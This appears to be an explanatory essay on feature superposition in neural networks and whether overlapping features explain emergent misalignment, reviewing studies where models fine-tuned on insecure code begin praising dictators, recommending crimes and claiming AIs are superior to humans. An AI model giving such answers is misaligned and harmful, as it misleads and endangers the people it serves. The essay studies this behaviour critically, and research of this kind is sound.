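The reason two features overlap affects whether we should expect the same side effects in different models. Suppose "insecure code" and "toxic speech" overlap in a language model. If they overlap by chance, the side effects of training on insecure code should differ between models trained from different random starting weights. If they overlap because the same kinds of text contain both, most models trained on similar text should have the same side effects.

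### Words that occur together

Prieto and colleagues used the same kind of network as Elhage and colleagues, with a narrow hidden layer and a ReLU, but replaced the invented features with words. These were the 10,000 most common words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, leaving out words such as "the" and "of". Each input recorded which of the words appeared in a stretch of 20 lines or paragraphs, and the network trained on about 1.6 million such inputs. The researchers knew the true features, as in a toy model, but they occurred together as words do in real writing.

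In the earlier example of two features in one dimension, each feature was on in 100 of 10,000 inputs, independently of the other. The loss was 2 with opposite directions and 99 with a shared direction. If the features are instead on together in 50 inputs, opposite directions make them cancel out in all 50, for a loss of 100. A shared direction gets those 50 inputs exactly right, because both readings are the average of the two features. Its only errors are in the 100 inputs where one feature is on alone, which add 0.5 each, for a loss of 50. In a network without biases, a shared direction gives a lower loss than opposite ones whenever each feature is on in more than a third of the inputs where the other is on.

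Most work on superposition treats interference as noise, which a network should keep small or block with a threshold. Prieto and colleagues show that interference can also supply part of the correct answer. If the features are so strongly correlated that the data fit exactly into the available dimensions, the best network without a ReLU has this much interference in the reading of feature *i*:

$$\big(1 - \|w_i\|^2\big)\, f_i$$

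Here *f* is the feature's true value and ‖*w*‖ is the length of its direction. If two features in one dimension always occur together, each direction has a squared length of 0.5, so half of each feature's reading comes from the feature itself and half from its neighbour. When the feature is absent, the interference is zero. Real text meets this condition only roughly, so some false readings remain and the network still needs a ReLU and negative biases to suppress them.

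Weight decay, a common training setting that penalises large weights, also favours short directions. A network that filters out interference needs a direction of length about 1 for every feature, so the directions for 10,000 words have a total squared length of about 10,000. If related words support one another, the total can ideally be as low as the number of dimensions, which might be 1,000. Weight decay therefore favours helpful interference, especially when the network has far fewer dimensions than features.

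The trained networks did rely on interference. "Christmas" by itself produced a reading of only 0.2 instead of 1. Words such as "December" and "day" made up part of the difference, and interference improved the reading in 81% of the test passages that contained "Christmas". The network could hardly reconstruct "Beatles" when the word appeared alone, but in real passages its readings for "Beatles" accounted for more than half of the variation in whether the word appeared.

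With this arrangement, the network can fail to rebuild a word in an unusual setting. It could rebuild "mbar", a unit of air pressure, among other weather terms but not elsewhere. Helpful interference is itself a learned association, and it helps only while new texts follow the same patterns as the training texts.

Filtering was still needed even though some interference was helpful. In a network with 800 dimensions, a simple readout could recover the 522 most common words without a threshold, but recovering another 4,073 required one.

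### Clusters, circles and maps

When Prieto and colleagues plotted the word directions from a network with 200 dimensions, related words formed clusters. One cluster was for sport and another was for science, with separate areas for medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions, but weight decay restored them.

Even words that the network reconstructed poorly tended to be in a sensible cluster. A network can apparently place a rare word near related words before it has enough capacity to represent the word accurately. Liu and colleagues found that rare features overlap more than common ones, but the features in their toy model were independent. In real text, much of the extra overlap may be with related features.

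The directions for the months formed a circle that reflected how often the months appear in the same passages. January, for example, appears with December and February more often than with August. "Christmas" and "summer" pointed towards the months they usually appear with. If a passage mentioned every month, the months' effects on "Christmas" almost cancelled out, so a full list did not produce a false "Christmas".

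Which features end up close together depends on the number of dimensions as well as the data. The researchers made artificial data with 12 features arranged in a ring, like the months, so that neighbours tended to occur together. With fewer than six dimensions, the network arranged the features in a circle. With six to ten, it stored them as opposite pairs, as if they were unrelated. With 12, each feature had its own dimension and none overlapped. Two features can therefore be close in one network and at right angles in a larger one trained on the same data.

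A third reason some features are close is that the task requires it. Prieto and colleagues trained another network to identify the direction of one American city from another, and it arranged 1,000 cities roughly as they are on a map. No pair of cities appeared more than once, so the cities could not have become neighbours by occurring together. The network had learned two quantities, much like latitude and longitude. Accuracy fell from 98% to 93% when the researchers kept only the directions representing those quantities, and to 22% when they removed only those directions.

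Nearby cities in this network are nearby values of the same two quantities, so they do not interfere in the usual sense. Pushing the activations north would move every city at once. This distinction is hard to draw in a language model, where a circle of months could come from words that occur together, from a calculation about dates, or from both.

Prieto and colleagues do not have a full theory of when a network uses interference and when it filters it out. The word networks are also much simpler than a language model, but they found similar clusters and a circle of months in a small two-layer language network, and a circle of weekdays when they used a broader collection of web text. Earlier researchers had also found clusters of related features when they trained SAEs on full-sized language models.

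### Incidental and structural interference

Ivanov and colleagues draw a similar distinction. They call interference incidental if a network packs unrelated features, such as marine biology and abstract algebra, together to save space. They call it structural if the features share dimensions because they are related. The days of the week, for instance, might share a plane so that the network can represent their order.

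Incidental neighbours are not entirely random, though, because the data influence which unrelated features are cheap to overlap.

Their main example has five features in three dimensions. "Rock", "paper" and "scissors" form a triangle in a plane, while "heads" and "tails" point in opposite directions along an axis perpendicular to that plane. The first three features interfere with one another but not with the other two. A list of five separate directions, like the lists SAEs produce, leaves out this grouping.

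One way to find the groups is to compare every pair of directions, but if there are thousands in no particular order, the groups are hard to see. Ivanov and colleagues instead put the directions into the columns of a matrix *W* and calculate what they call the frame operator, which is the same whatever order the columns are in:

$$F = WW^{\top} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

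The numbers on the diagonal measure how crowded each dimension is. The three hand-game features, which have length 1 and are spread evenly over the plane, contribute 1.5 to each of its dimensions. The two coin features contribute 2 to their axis. Dividing 1 by these numbers gives each feature's capacity, which is 2/3 for the hand game and 1/2 for the coin.

In a real network, the groups would not line up so neatly with the axes. The method therefore looks for the directions that *F* stretches without turning, called eigenvectors, and sorts them into sets by how much *F* stretches them. Features that occupy different sets cannot interfere. A feature spread over several sets can interfere with features in each of them.

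The calculation shows which features can interfere, but not why they ended up close together. Elhage's networks formed the same triangle from three unrelated features, which would give an identical matrix. The stretching also can't always show which features interfere with each other. If the example had two coins on separate axes, both axes would have the value 2, and the stretching alone could not distinguish two independent pairs from four features that all interfere. To tell incidental from structural interference, researchers also need to know how the features are related in the data or the task.

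The example also shows that related features can suppress each other. "Rock" and "scissors" are 120 degrees apart, so activity on one lowers the reading of the other. This is useful if a player can choose only one.

### How mixed are real neurons?

Most of the evidence concerns individual neurons, because nobody has a list of a language model's true features. With such a list, researchers could count how many neighbouring features are unrelated.

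The older evidence suggested that neurons were very mixed. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) studied a small language model in which many neurons responded to seemingly unrelated inputs. It used an SAE to break a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, most of them much easier to describe than the neurons. Cammarata notes that the median neuron in that study scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning the rater could not guess what it did.

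Cammarata's own estimates, from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, are very different. A neuron in this model can activate positively or negatively, and Cammarata counts each direction separately, as a "pole". Roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. Larger models, including Kimi K3, gave similar results.

Counting a neuron's positive and negative poles separately makes sense for someone trying to understand the neuron, but it can understate how much features share. Suppose a neuron is positive for French and negative for chess. Each pole responds to a single feature, but both use the same output vector, so training that changed the vector for French would also change it for chess.

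The 90% figure also depends on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations the researchers include. A neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Some of its responses looked unrelated until the researchers noticed that the next word was "boat". Cammarata therefore treats the figure as a rough guide. Cammarata also examined smaller samples more closely and, counting only strong activations, found that about 97% of neurons were free of arbitrary mixtures.

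Cammarata also re-examined InceptionV1, the image classifier that supplied some of the best-known evidence for superposition. One of its neurons responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape common to both.

Cammarata trained improved versions of the classifier across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller networks covered broader categories rather than combining unrelated things. For example, one neuron responded to many kinds of car, whereas a larger network had separate neurons for different kinds. If this is typical, a network short of neurons will merge related features before unrelated ones, as in Prieto's clusters but not in Elhage's networks.

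Other researchers are less convinced. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks researchers understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work internally. Hilton's and Cammarata's estimates could both be right, because someone could know the main function of most neurons without knowing how they work together.

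Tigges and colleagues provide more systematic evidence from a related model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many groups of neurons, called experts. When they silenced the weakest 92.2% of the chosen experts' activations on each token, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They then traced what made neurons fire and how later parts of the network used their output. Most neurons had only one role, or one that mattered far more than their others.

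A few neurons had several roles, and it can be hard to tell whether they are related. For example, one neuron is mainly about Colorado but occasionally has a role involving "Tornado". The overlap might be accidental, but Colorado has tornadoes, and the two words end in the same three letters.

Strong activations may be the right ones to study to explain most of what a model does, but they are less informative about small side effects. Unrelated features may mix most in the weak activations, and a 2.9% rise in loss shows that these have some influence.

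The result also comes from only one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number of neurons needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

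In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai also found that neurons seemed specialised partly because the router sent their expert only a narrow range of tokens. This may not apply to the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, since its router depends much less on which token it receives. None of these measurements tests Cammarata's 90% figure directly, because a neuron that is seldom needed can still represent two features.

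Researchers also get different answers because they measure different things. *NeuronScope* (2026) looks at the texts that make a neuron fire and reports that many neurons respond to several distinct patterns. Shone and Dunlap look at what a neuron adds to the model's output. Their "John" neuron, from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, counts as mixed by the first measure but not the second.

Shone and Dunlap also switched neurons off to see which ones a model used to recall a fact. They usually had to switch off many neurons before the model got the fact wrong, but most of those neurons represented related concepts. So even when a fact is spread over many neurons, it may share them mostly with related facts.

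### Overlap between the outputs of clean neurons

*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* argues that finding neurons that respond to several features does not prove that a network uses superposition. Superposition can also occur when each neuron responds to only one feature, because the neurons can still write their outputs along overlapping directions.

The residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds, likely holds more features than it has dimensions. In the largest Gemma 3 model, the stream has 5,376 dimensions and each token needs 286,000 neurons, or about 53 per dimension. The neurons' output vectors therefore cannot all be at right angles to one another. However, many of the neurons may write the same features, so this count does not prove that there are more features than dimensions.

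Linsefors similarly expects more packing in the stream than in the neurons because the stream needs much more compression. Packing features everywhere would also create too much noise, and correcting the errors would probably take more resources than the packing saved. These are arguments, based partly on toy models, rather than measurements of how close together unrelated features are in the stream.

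SAEs offer the most direct view of those directions, and they find more features than dimensions. But researchers choose how many features an SAE may have, so finding many doesn't show that the model uses them all, and even nearly random SAEs can score well. The clusters of related features are stronger evidence, because random directions would not put similar concepts together. The closest pairs of features in a language model are therefore probably often related, while unrelated features are more likely to have the small overlaps that crowding makes unavoidable.

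## How could training one feature strengthen another?

Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry* that training one feature should also strengthen its neighbours. They wanted to explain emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions.

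Suppose training moves a layer's activations by an amount *α* along $d_i$, the direction for "insecure code". If the network reads another feature along $d_j$, that reading changes by

$$\Delta f_j = \alpha\,\langle d_j, d_i \rangle$$

The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which equals the cosine similarity if both directions have length 1. If the cosine similarity between "insecure code" and "toxic speech" is 0.2, raising the first by 1 raises the second by 0.2. Minegishi and colleagues call this gradient spillover.

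The argument assumes that the network reads each feature along the same direction it writes it, but it may not. Suppose two features are 60 degrees apart in a plane, written along (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.87). If the network reads the second along (0, 1.15), the second feature gives a reading of 1 and the first gives 0, so strengthening the first doesn't affect the reading of the second. Under superposition, though, at least some readouts must overlap with other features.

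Training changes a network's weights, which the network then uses to compute activations afresh for each input. A weight change learned from one input may therefore have a large effect on the activations for a second input and almost none on those for a third. The argument also does not account for this variation, because it treats training as if it moved activations directly.

### From activations to weights

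The simplest case is a single linear layer, which multiplies an input *x* by a matrix of weights *W*. Suppose that, for this input, training pushes the output in the direction *u*. Gradient descent, the standard method of training, then changes the weights by

$$\Delta W = \eta\, u\, x^{\top}$$

where *η* sets the size of the step. *VisionHOPE* (2026) gives this form for a single example. The expression is an outer product, a table in which each entry multiplies one number from *u* by one number from *x*. A weight therefore changes only if its input is active and its output needs correcting. This resembles the Hebbian rule, with the correction in place of the receiving neuron's activity.

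Now give the layer a new input *x′* and read its output along another direction, *v*. The reading has changed by

$$v \cdot \Delta W x' = \eta\,(x \cdot x')\,(v \cdot u)$$

The effect is the overlap of the two inputs times the overlap of the two output directions. Suppose every vector has length 1, *η* is 1, the inputs have an overlap of 0.5 and the output directions have an overlap of 0.2. The readings then change as follows.

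| | Trained feature | Neighbouring feature |
|---|---|---|
| Training input | 1 | 0.2 |
| New input | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The short argument gives the 0.2 in the top row. The bottom row applies to emergent misalignment, because the harmful answers are to questions that were not in the training data. In that row, the neighbour gets only 10% of the trained effect. The trained feature rises five times as much as the neighbour, so an emergently misaligned model should also tend to produce insecure code where nobody wants it.

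If both overlaps were random, each would typically be about 0.02 in a layer with 2,304 dimensions, by the 1/√*d* rule. Their product would be about 0.0004, which is negligible for one pair. But real inputs usually overlap more than this because they share features. For example, two prompts may both be in English and ask an assistant for help.

A similar formula holds for a whole network. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) shows that a small training step on one input changes the prediction on another roughly in proportion to the error on the training input and to how similarly the network's outputs for the two inputs depend on its weights. In the paper's example, training a network to recognise handwritten digits using a picture of a 4 makes it more likely to call a 9 a 4, because the two look alike, but has little effect on its predictions for pictures of very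 different digits.

This describes one small step, and the similarities could change as training continues. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) reports that the pattern of similarities barely changed while language models were being fine-tuned, with a cosine above 0.99 between the earlier and later patterns. The one-step argument may therefore be a fair guide to a whole run. However, the exact product above holds only for plain gradient descent. The Muon optimiser, for example, reshapes each update so that its strong and weak components have the same size, according to *Sharp Capacity Scaling of Spectral Optimizers in Learning Associative Memory* (2026).

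### What blocks the effect and what allows it

A threshold can stop a small spillover from having any effect. If a later layer ignores any reading below 0.3, a rise from 0 to 0.1 makes no difference to its output. But the weights have still changed, and a training effect four times as large would raise the reading to 0.4, above the threshold. The original rise of 0.1 would also be enough if something else in the text had already brought the reading to 0.25.

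Spillovers from different examples can also cancel. Suppose each of 10,000 training examples changes a neighbour's reading by 0.001. If the changes are up or down at random, they typically add up to about 0.1, compared with 10 if they are all upwards. Broad training data push the outputs in many directions, so much of the interference should cancel. In a narrow dataset, every example trains the same kind of behaviour on similar inputs, so the small effects tend to have the same sign. The total is still limited, because the updates shrink as the model learns the task and its error falls.

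The most important protection against spillover is training data that would penalise the mistakes it causes. *Birth of a Transformer* (Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues, 2023) shows that in a simplified language model, the gradient for one layer is a sum of outer products, each weighted by the difference between the model's probability for a word and the word's true probability. If spillover makes a word too likely in some training text, this difference produces an update that makes the word less likely.

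Such corrections can remove a false association with little loss of what the network learned. In the table, the neighbour's reading on the new input is 0.1 too high. If the data include that input, one training step can subtract 0.1 along *v* and bring the reading back to zero. Because of the same two overlaps, this step also lowers the trained feature's reading on the original input by 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.01, so the network keeps 99% of what it learned.

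Pretraining, the first and longest stage of a language model's training, constantly makes corrections of this kind across a vast range of text. The overlaps remain, but pretraining adjusts weights and thresholds until the interference does little damage on the kinds of text in the data. Fine-tuning on insecure code disturbs that balance, and the new data may contain nothing that would restore it. For example, Minegishi and colleagues tested their models with questions including "What is your wish?" If the fine-tuning data contains only code, a more toxic answer to that question doesn't increase the loss.

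However, the training inputs may limit this spillover. In the table, the neighbour's reading also rises by 0.2 on the training input. If toxic speech made the model worse at predicting the code, perhaps by adding insults to the comments, training would remove that 0.2. In a single linear layer, this would also remove the 0.1 on the new input, because the correction carries over in the same proportion as the original error. The spillover survives in this simple case only if the toxic feature doesn't make the model worse at predicting the code.

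Insecure code could be easier to predict for a model that represents the code's author as malicious. Training would then strengthen the malicious feature directly, whatever its angle to "insecure code", and the result would be a learned inference rather than spillover. The formula cannot distinguish these cases because it assumes that training pushes only along the "insecure code" direction.

Training can also strengthen an answer that has no overlap with the one it targets. A language model's probabilities have to add up to 1, so if training makes one answer less likely, at least one other must become more likely. Ren and Sutherland show that most of the lost probability goes to the answer that was already most likely, which they call the squeezing effect. Suppose three answers have probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, and one large training step discourages the third. The probabilities become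 about 83%, 14% and 2%. The second answer becomes less likely even though training didn't discourage it. Developers often train models on examples of answers to avoid, and the resulting rise in the most likely answer could easily be mistaken for spillover.

### Catastrophic interference

Researchers first noticed the destructive effects of this process. In 1989, McCloskey and Cohen taught a small network the 17 sums that involve adding one, such as 1 + 5, and then the 17 that involve adding two. French (1999), in the review *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, reports that the network's score on the first set fell from 100% to 20% within five rounds of training on the second, to 1% after ten, and to zero by the fifteenth. McCloskey and Cohen called this catastrophic interference. People forget much more gradually. In an earlier experiment, volunteers learned to pair nonsense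 syllables with adjectives, such as "dax" with "regal", and their memory of these pairs faded slowly as they learned new adjectives for the same syllables.

The two-overlap formula suggests why the network did so badly. The inputs 1 + 5 and 2 + 5 have a lot in common, so training the network to answer 7 to 2 + 5 also makes it more likely to answer 7 to 1 + 5. This spillover is also forgetting, because strengthening the wrong answer displaces the right one. Once the first set of sums is no longer in the training data, nothing corrects the error.

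French (1991), in *Using Semi-Distributed Representations to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Connectionist Networks*, argued that overlap between representations was the direct cause of forgetting. After a network with eight hidden units learned eleven associations and then a twelfth, it needed 330 rounds of training on average to relearn one of the originals. To reduce the overlap, French changed the training so that each association relied mainly on a few highly active units. Relearning then took 81 rounds with one such unit and 53 with two, but with four the benefit almost disappeared. The improvement with one or two units fits the outer product, since the weights from a nearly inactive unit hardly change.

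The overlap that lets new learning damage other knowledge also lets a network generalise, so French expected that reducing it would make generalisation worse. A table that stored every sum separately would never lose one when another was entered, but it would have no answer for a sum that had not been entered.

Earlier training can also protect a network from interference. French's review describes work by McRae and Hetherington, who trained networks on random samples from a subject before teaching them new items. If the subject was regular enough, catastrophic interference disappeared. The new items resembled what the networks had already learned, so learning them presumably took only small changes. This protection should be weaker when fine-tuning teaches a behaviour that the model rarely showed before, because the errors are larger.

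French also describes an experiment on rats that suggests new learning can erase old memories in brains too. The rats learned to expect food 40 seconds after a trial began, then after 8 seconds, and then after 40 again. They learned the 40-second interval no faster the second time, as if they had lost all trace of it. Rats that had learned both intervals together could switch between them quickly. Networks also retain old knowledge better if training mixes it with the new. However, slow relearning is only indirect evidence that a memory has been lost.

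### Measuring interference feature by feature

Early experiments tested a network's answers, while more recent ones track individual features. The recent results suggest that overlap between features causes the most harm when combined with other weaknesses.

In *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting*, Wasilewski, Woźniak and colleagues (2026) invented a set of features, as Elhage and colleagues had done, and trained a small network on a series of tasks that used different features. They mixed some old examples into each new task. Features that were both weakly represented and heavily overlapping faded the most, especially soon after the network was first trained on them. Strongly represented features often survived despite a large overlap. This may be because a change of 0.1 removes half of a feature represented at strength 0.2 but only a tenth of one at strength 1. The pattern comes from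 a curve fitted to a toy network, so it may not hold in larger models.

*Putting a Face to Forgetting* (Masip, van de Ven and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes several ways a network can lose a feature. The feature's direction can turn towards another feature's, its vector can shrink, or it can change so that later layers no longer decode it correctly. In the paper's simplified model, a feature that is absent from a new task (an input overlap of zero) gets no gradient and does not change. The features most at risk are active in both tasks but have opposite implications in each. A feature that is active but irrelevant to the new task is also vulnerable, because nothing in the training preserves it.

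Masip and colleagues then trained an image classifier on five pairs of categories, one pair after another. Its accuracy on each pair fell as it learned the next ones, but the overlap between the important features hardly changed. The features had mostly become weaker. They also rebuilt the final readout to match the features' new directions, but this restored accuracy only for the first pair. Overlap was greater in a harder version of the task, where the classifier had to choose among all the categories. The experiments were small, and the features were estimated with a method related to the SAE, but the results show that a network can forget without its features moving closer together.

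*Knowledge in Superposition* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2024) studied the input half of the formula in language models. Some methods of correcting a fact in a model add a single outer product to one layer's weights. The effect on any other fact is the size of the edit times the overlap between the two facts' inputs to that layer. Hu and colleagues measured this overlap for pairs among 128 facts in eleven models. The overlaps averaged zero and most were close to it, but a few were very large. Larger models had less overlap. The editing method discounts directions that many facts share, and without that adjustment the inputs showed no tendency to be at right angles. Ordinary fine-tuning makes no such adjustment, so it may cause more interference than these figures suggest.

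In the first layer, the overlap between the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky and the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky was above 0.95 in four models. Hu and colleagues expect that editing that layer to change Mayakovsky's native language to French would also change Bukovsky's. "Windows 8.1" and "Mac OS X 10.1" were just as close in one model. Hu and colleagues regard such pairs as related in meaning, but the names in each pair also end in the same characters. The first layer may therefore be responding to spelling, which would make the overlap more accidental than it appears.

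A single edit usually does little harm elsewhere in a model, but dozens or hundreds of edits made with the same methods can make the model unusable. Hu and colleagues attribute this to interference that grows in proportion to the number of edits. If the overlaps had independent random signs, the interference would grow only with the square root of the number of edits, but it would still build up because nothing in the procedure removes it.

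Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, measured spillover in what models write. They made 1,320 short texts, many of them bizarre, and trained language models on one at a time, mixed with ordinary training data. After learning a text in which joy was associated with the colour vermilion, a model also used "vermilion" for sand, polluted water and human skin. The effect was much weaker but still present when the question had nothing to do with colour. Input overlap would predict this difference, because questions about colour have more in common with the training text.

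The spillover was greatest when the model had given the key word a low probability in the text before training. There was very little if that probability was above about one in 1,000. A less probable word may need more updates before the error disappears, and each update has side effects. The size of a single update can't explain the difference, because the error is one minus the word's probability, which is almost the same at one in 1,000 as at one in 100,000.

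Sun and colleagues reduced the spillover by 50–95%, either by adding text that made the surprising word less abrupt or by discarding the largest changes to the weights. The models still learned the new text, which shows that much of the spillover was unnecessary. But Sun and colleagues did not measure the angles between feature directions, so the spread of "vermilion" could have come from shared inputs, overlapping outputs or both.

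## Does closeness to harmful features explain why narrow training can cause broad misbehaviour?

The spread of "vermilion" from joy to sand was harmless, but in 2025 Betley and colleagues found a more troubling case. They fine-tuned language models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, on about 6,000 examples of insecure code, and the models began to praise dictators and recommend crimes when asked about unrelated subjects. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives Betley's rates for this behaviour, known as emergent misalignment, as 20% of answers to eight selected questions and 6% on a broader set of 48, so most answers were still normal.

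*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that secure code did not have this effect. Insecure code also had little effect when the user had asked for it as material for a security course. The insecure code was nearly identical with or without that request, so the misalignment seems to depend on what the code implies about the assistant that wrote it.

### Measuring the distance to toxic features

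Minegishi and colleagues attribute emergent misalignment to the spillover described in the previous section. They tested this on five models: Gemma-2 2B, 9B and 27B, Llama-3.1 8B, and gpt-oss 20B.

To find the relevant features, they used SAEs published by other researchers. They showed each model samples of code, each followed by an instruction to classify it as secure or insecure. One insecure sample let every user of a computer read and change a file, while a secure one let only the owner read it. They recorded the SAE features at the last token of the prompt and kept the 100 that correlated most strongly with insecure code, and another 100 for secure code. For the toxic features, they compared texts that scored at least 0.9 for toxicity with texts that scored at most 0.1.

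They then averaged the highest cosine similarities between the features in each code list and the toxic features. In Gemma-2 2B, the average was 0.209 for insecure code and 0.047 for secure code. Insecure code was also closer to toxicity in the other four models, and in almost every layer. In Gemma-2 2B, features for incorrect health, career and legal advice were closer to the toxic features than those for correct advice.

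To measure misalignment, the researchers asked the fine-tuned models eight open-ended questions, such as what they would do as ruler of the world. One model said it would abolish taxes and start a cult. GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to 100 for agreement with human values and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored low on values but was reasonably coherent.

As Gemma-2 2B trained on insecure code, its activations on these questions moved quickly towards the insecure features. They also moved towards the toxic features, but not towards the secure ones. The number of misaligned answers rose over the same period. Spillover predicts this, but most other explanations also predict that harmful features become more active as a model becomes more harmful. A stricter test would check whether the toxic features rose by the fraction their cosines imply.

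Finally, Minegishi and colleagues mixed secure and insecure code and removed the half of the samples whose activations were closest to the toxic features. They compared this with removing a random half and, for the smaller model, with using a language model to filter samples by how dangerous it judged them to be. The table shows the number of misaligned answers after training on the remaining samples.

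| Training data | Gemma-2 2B | Gemma-2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 87 | 62 |
| Random half removed | 84 | 53 |
| Filtered by a language-model judge | 59 | – |
| Half nearest to toxic features removed | 57 | 27 |

The geometric filter clearly beat random removal in both models. But its results differed from the judge's by only two answers, which is weak evidence that either method is better. The judge was also at a disadvantage, because it was instructed to ignore code that was merely buggy or badly written and to look for violence, sexual content and criminal planning. A judge instructed to look for security flaws might have done better.

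### Is 0.209 a large cosine?

Whether cosines of 0.209 and 0.047 are small depends on how close unrelated features would be, which we can estimate separately from the paper.

Gemma-2 2B has 2,304 dimensions, so by the 1/√*d* rule two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, above or below zero. But Minegishi and colleagues took the highest cosines, not typical ones. If we compare one direction with 100 random others, the largest of the 100 cosines is on average about 2.5 times the typical size:

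$$\frac{2.5}{\sqrt{2304}} \approx 0.05$$

The secure features are therefore about as close to the toxic ones as random directions would be, while the insecure features are about four times as close. A single cosine of 0.209 would be ten times the typical size, which is practically impossible by chance.

This makes accidental crowding an unlikely explanation for the closeness. The same pattern also appeared in models from three developers, which accidental overlaps would be unlikely to produce. Minegishi and colleagues suggest that features end up close when they occur together in the training text. A model that connects insecure code with toxic speech is therefore more like the child who fears spaniels after a terrier's bite than the one who fears metal poles.

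The way the researchers chose the features might also explain why the two sets are close. A model about to label code "insecure" and a model reading toxic text may both activate features for bad things in general, so the two lists might even share some features. A feature's cosine with itself is 1, so if about 17 of the 100 insecure features were also on the toxic list and the rest were no closer than chance, the average would again be about 0.21. Minegishi and colleagues do not report how many features the lists share. If they share many, training on insecure code strengthens some harmful features directly, and no spillover between neighbours is needed.

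The toxic features also match the misbehaviour imperfectly. The words they promote most strongly are nearly all swear words, but the misaligned answers the paper quotes contain none. One says that women should not hold power, and another that AIs are superior to humans.

### Where the geometry does not fit

Gemma-2 2B gave 56 misaligned answers after training on secure code, even though secure code was no closer to toxicity than expected by chance. Closeness to toxic features therefore cannot explain those answers. Fine-tuning may damage small models more generally. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that the usual misalignment score does not separate misalignment from a general loss of capability, and that the score can change substantially when a different judge rates the same answers.

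In the filtering experiment, the count fell to 57, close to the 56 for secure code alone, so the filter might have removed most of the insecure code. If so, the filtered model should have been worse at predicting insecure code than the model whose data was cut at random, but it was slightly better. Perhaps the filter removed the most obviously malicious samples and left many ordinary mistakes.

Comparisons between models give the theory only limited support. Within the Gemma family, the models whose insecure features were closer to toxicity gave more misaligned answers. But three models would fall in this order by chance one time in six, and the relationship did not hold across families. An SAE's directions also depend partly on how researchers trained it, so cosines from different SAEs may not be comparable.

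Betley's classroom experiment is harder to reconcile with the theory. If learning to write insecure code strengthened the features near "insecure code", the reason for the request should make little difference. A defender of the theory could reply that a flawed answer is unsurprising when the user asks for flawed code, so the model's prediction errors are smaller and training changes the weights less. Sun and colleagues found that unsurprising words also produced less spillover.

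Nadaf looked for the effect of the request at the first step of training. For Qwen2.5-14B, Nadaf calculated how one step of training on insecure code would change the weights, and compared this with the change that would make misaligned answers to unrelated questions more likely. The cosine between the two changes was 0.019, compared with 0.000003 for a random change. The first step pushed about 7% harder towards misaligned answers on the insecure code than on the same code requested for teaching, and this difference had the same sign for 69% of the groups of questions.

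So training on insecure code overlaps with misbehaviour from the start, but ordinary friendly chat had a higher cosine, 0.023. If this overlap were enough to cause misalignment, training on chat would cause at least as much. The classroom effect was also missing from the model's answers after training, of which 1.8–5.2% were misaligned with insecure code and 4.5–8.0% with the teaching version. The result of Betley's control may therefore depend on the model.

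### Closeness to the training prompts

Minegishi and colleagues measured the overlap between output directions. In the previous section's formula, a side effect also depends on how much the training input and the new input overlap, and there is evidence that this input overlap matters too.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, collected 822 questions that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. Before any fine-tuning, they measured how far the activations for each question were from the average activations for the harmful training prompts. They then fine-tuned the models and scored how harmful their answers were. Questions closer to the training prompts tended to get more harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm across 12 combinations of model and dataset. For the original models, the correlation was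 only −0.07.

These figures probably overstate how well distance predicts the answer to any single question, because Li and colleagues averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 questions and reported the best layer. For three of the four datasets (all but insecure code), the closer questions were also more open-ended, which could explain part of the pattern.

They also changed the format of the training data while keeping its content. In one case, they rewrote bad medical advice as computer code that returned the same advice. Such changes reduced misalignment by an average of 52.5%. This makes sense if the effect spreads only between similar inputs, since the test questions look more like requests for advice than like programming tasks.

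*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports compatible results. A model's activations before fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. When training and test prompts occupied more similar parts of activation space, fine-tuning also tended to shift their activations in more similar ways.

But resemblance has limits as an explanation. When Li and colleagues added a few random tokens to the end of a question, the harmfulness of the answers often changed a great deal, and distance did not reliably predict how. Resemblance also does not explain why the behaviour that spreads is malice. A model that had learned only to write flawed code should do the same when answering similar questions. This does happen to some extent. Minegishi and colleagues told their judge to use a separate category for Python code unrelated to the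 question, because "our models sometimes do this."

### A character the model already knew

The best-known alternative explanation is that training on bad answers leads a model to write like a kind of character it has already learned. A language model learns from stories, arguments and forum posts by all kinds of people, so it can write like a villain as well as like a helpful expert. If the narrow training examples look like a villain's work, writing like a villain is a good way to predict them. Villains do more than write insecure code, so the model starts to misbehave in other ways too.

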